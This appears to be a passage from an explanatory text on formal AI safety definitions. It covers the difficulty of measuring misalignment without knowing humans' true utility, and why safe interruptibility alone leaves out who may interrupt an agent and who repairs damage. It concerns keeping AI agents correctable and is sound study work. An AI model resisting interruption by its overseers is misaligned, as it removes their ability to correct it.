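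The definition makes the idea precise, but a designer can't calculate misalignment without knowing the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution have the same difficulty. Everitt and Hutter's method also assumes that the designers and the agent define actions and observations the same way, and they warn that subtle errors may arise if the definitions differ.

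A formal definition also doesn't determine which property people should want. Safe interruptibility was the wrong property for a warehouse robot that rain damages. The definition leaves out who may interrupt an agent, what should happen to unfinished work and who must repair the damage. The Singapore Consensus treats all three as part of making an agent interruptible.
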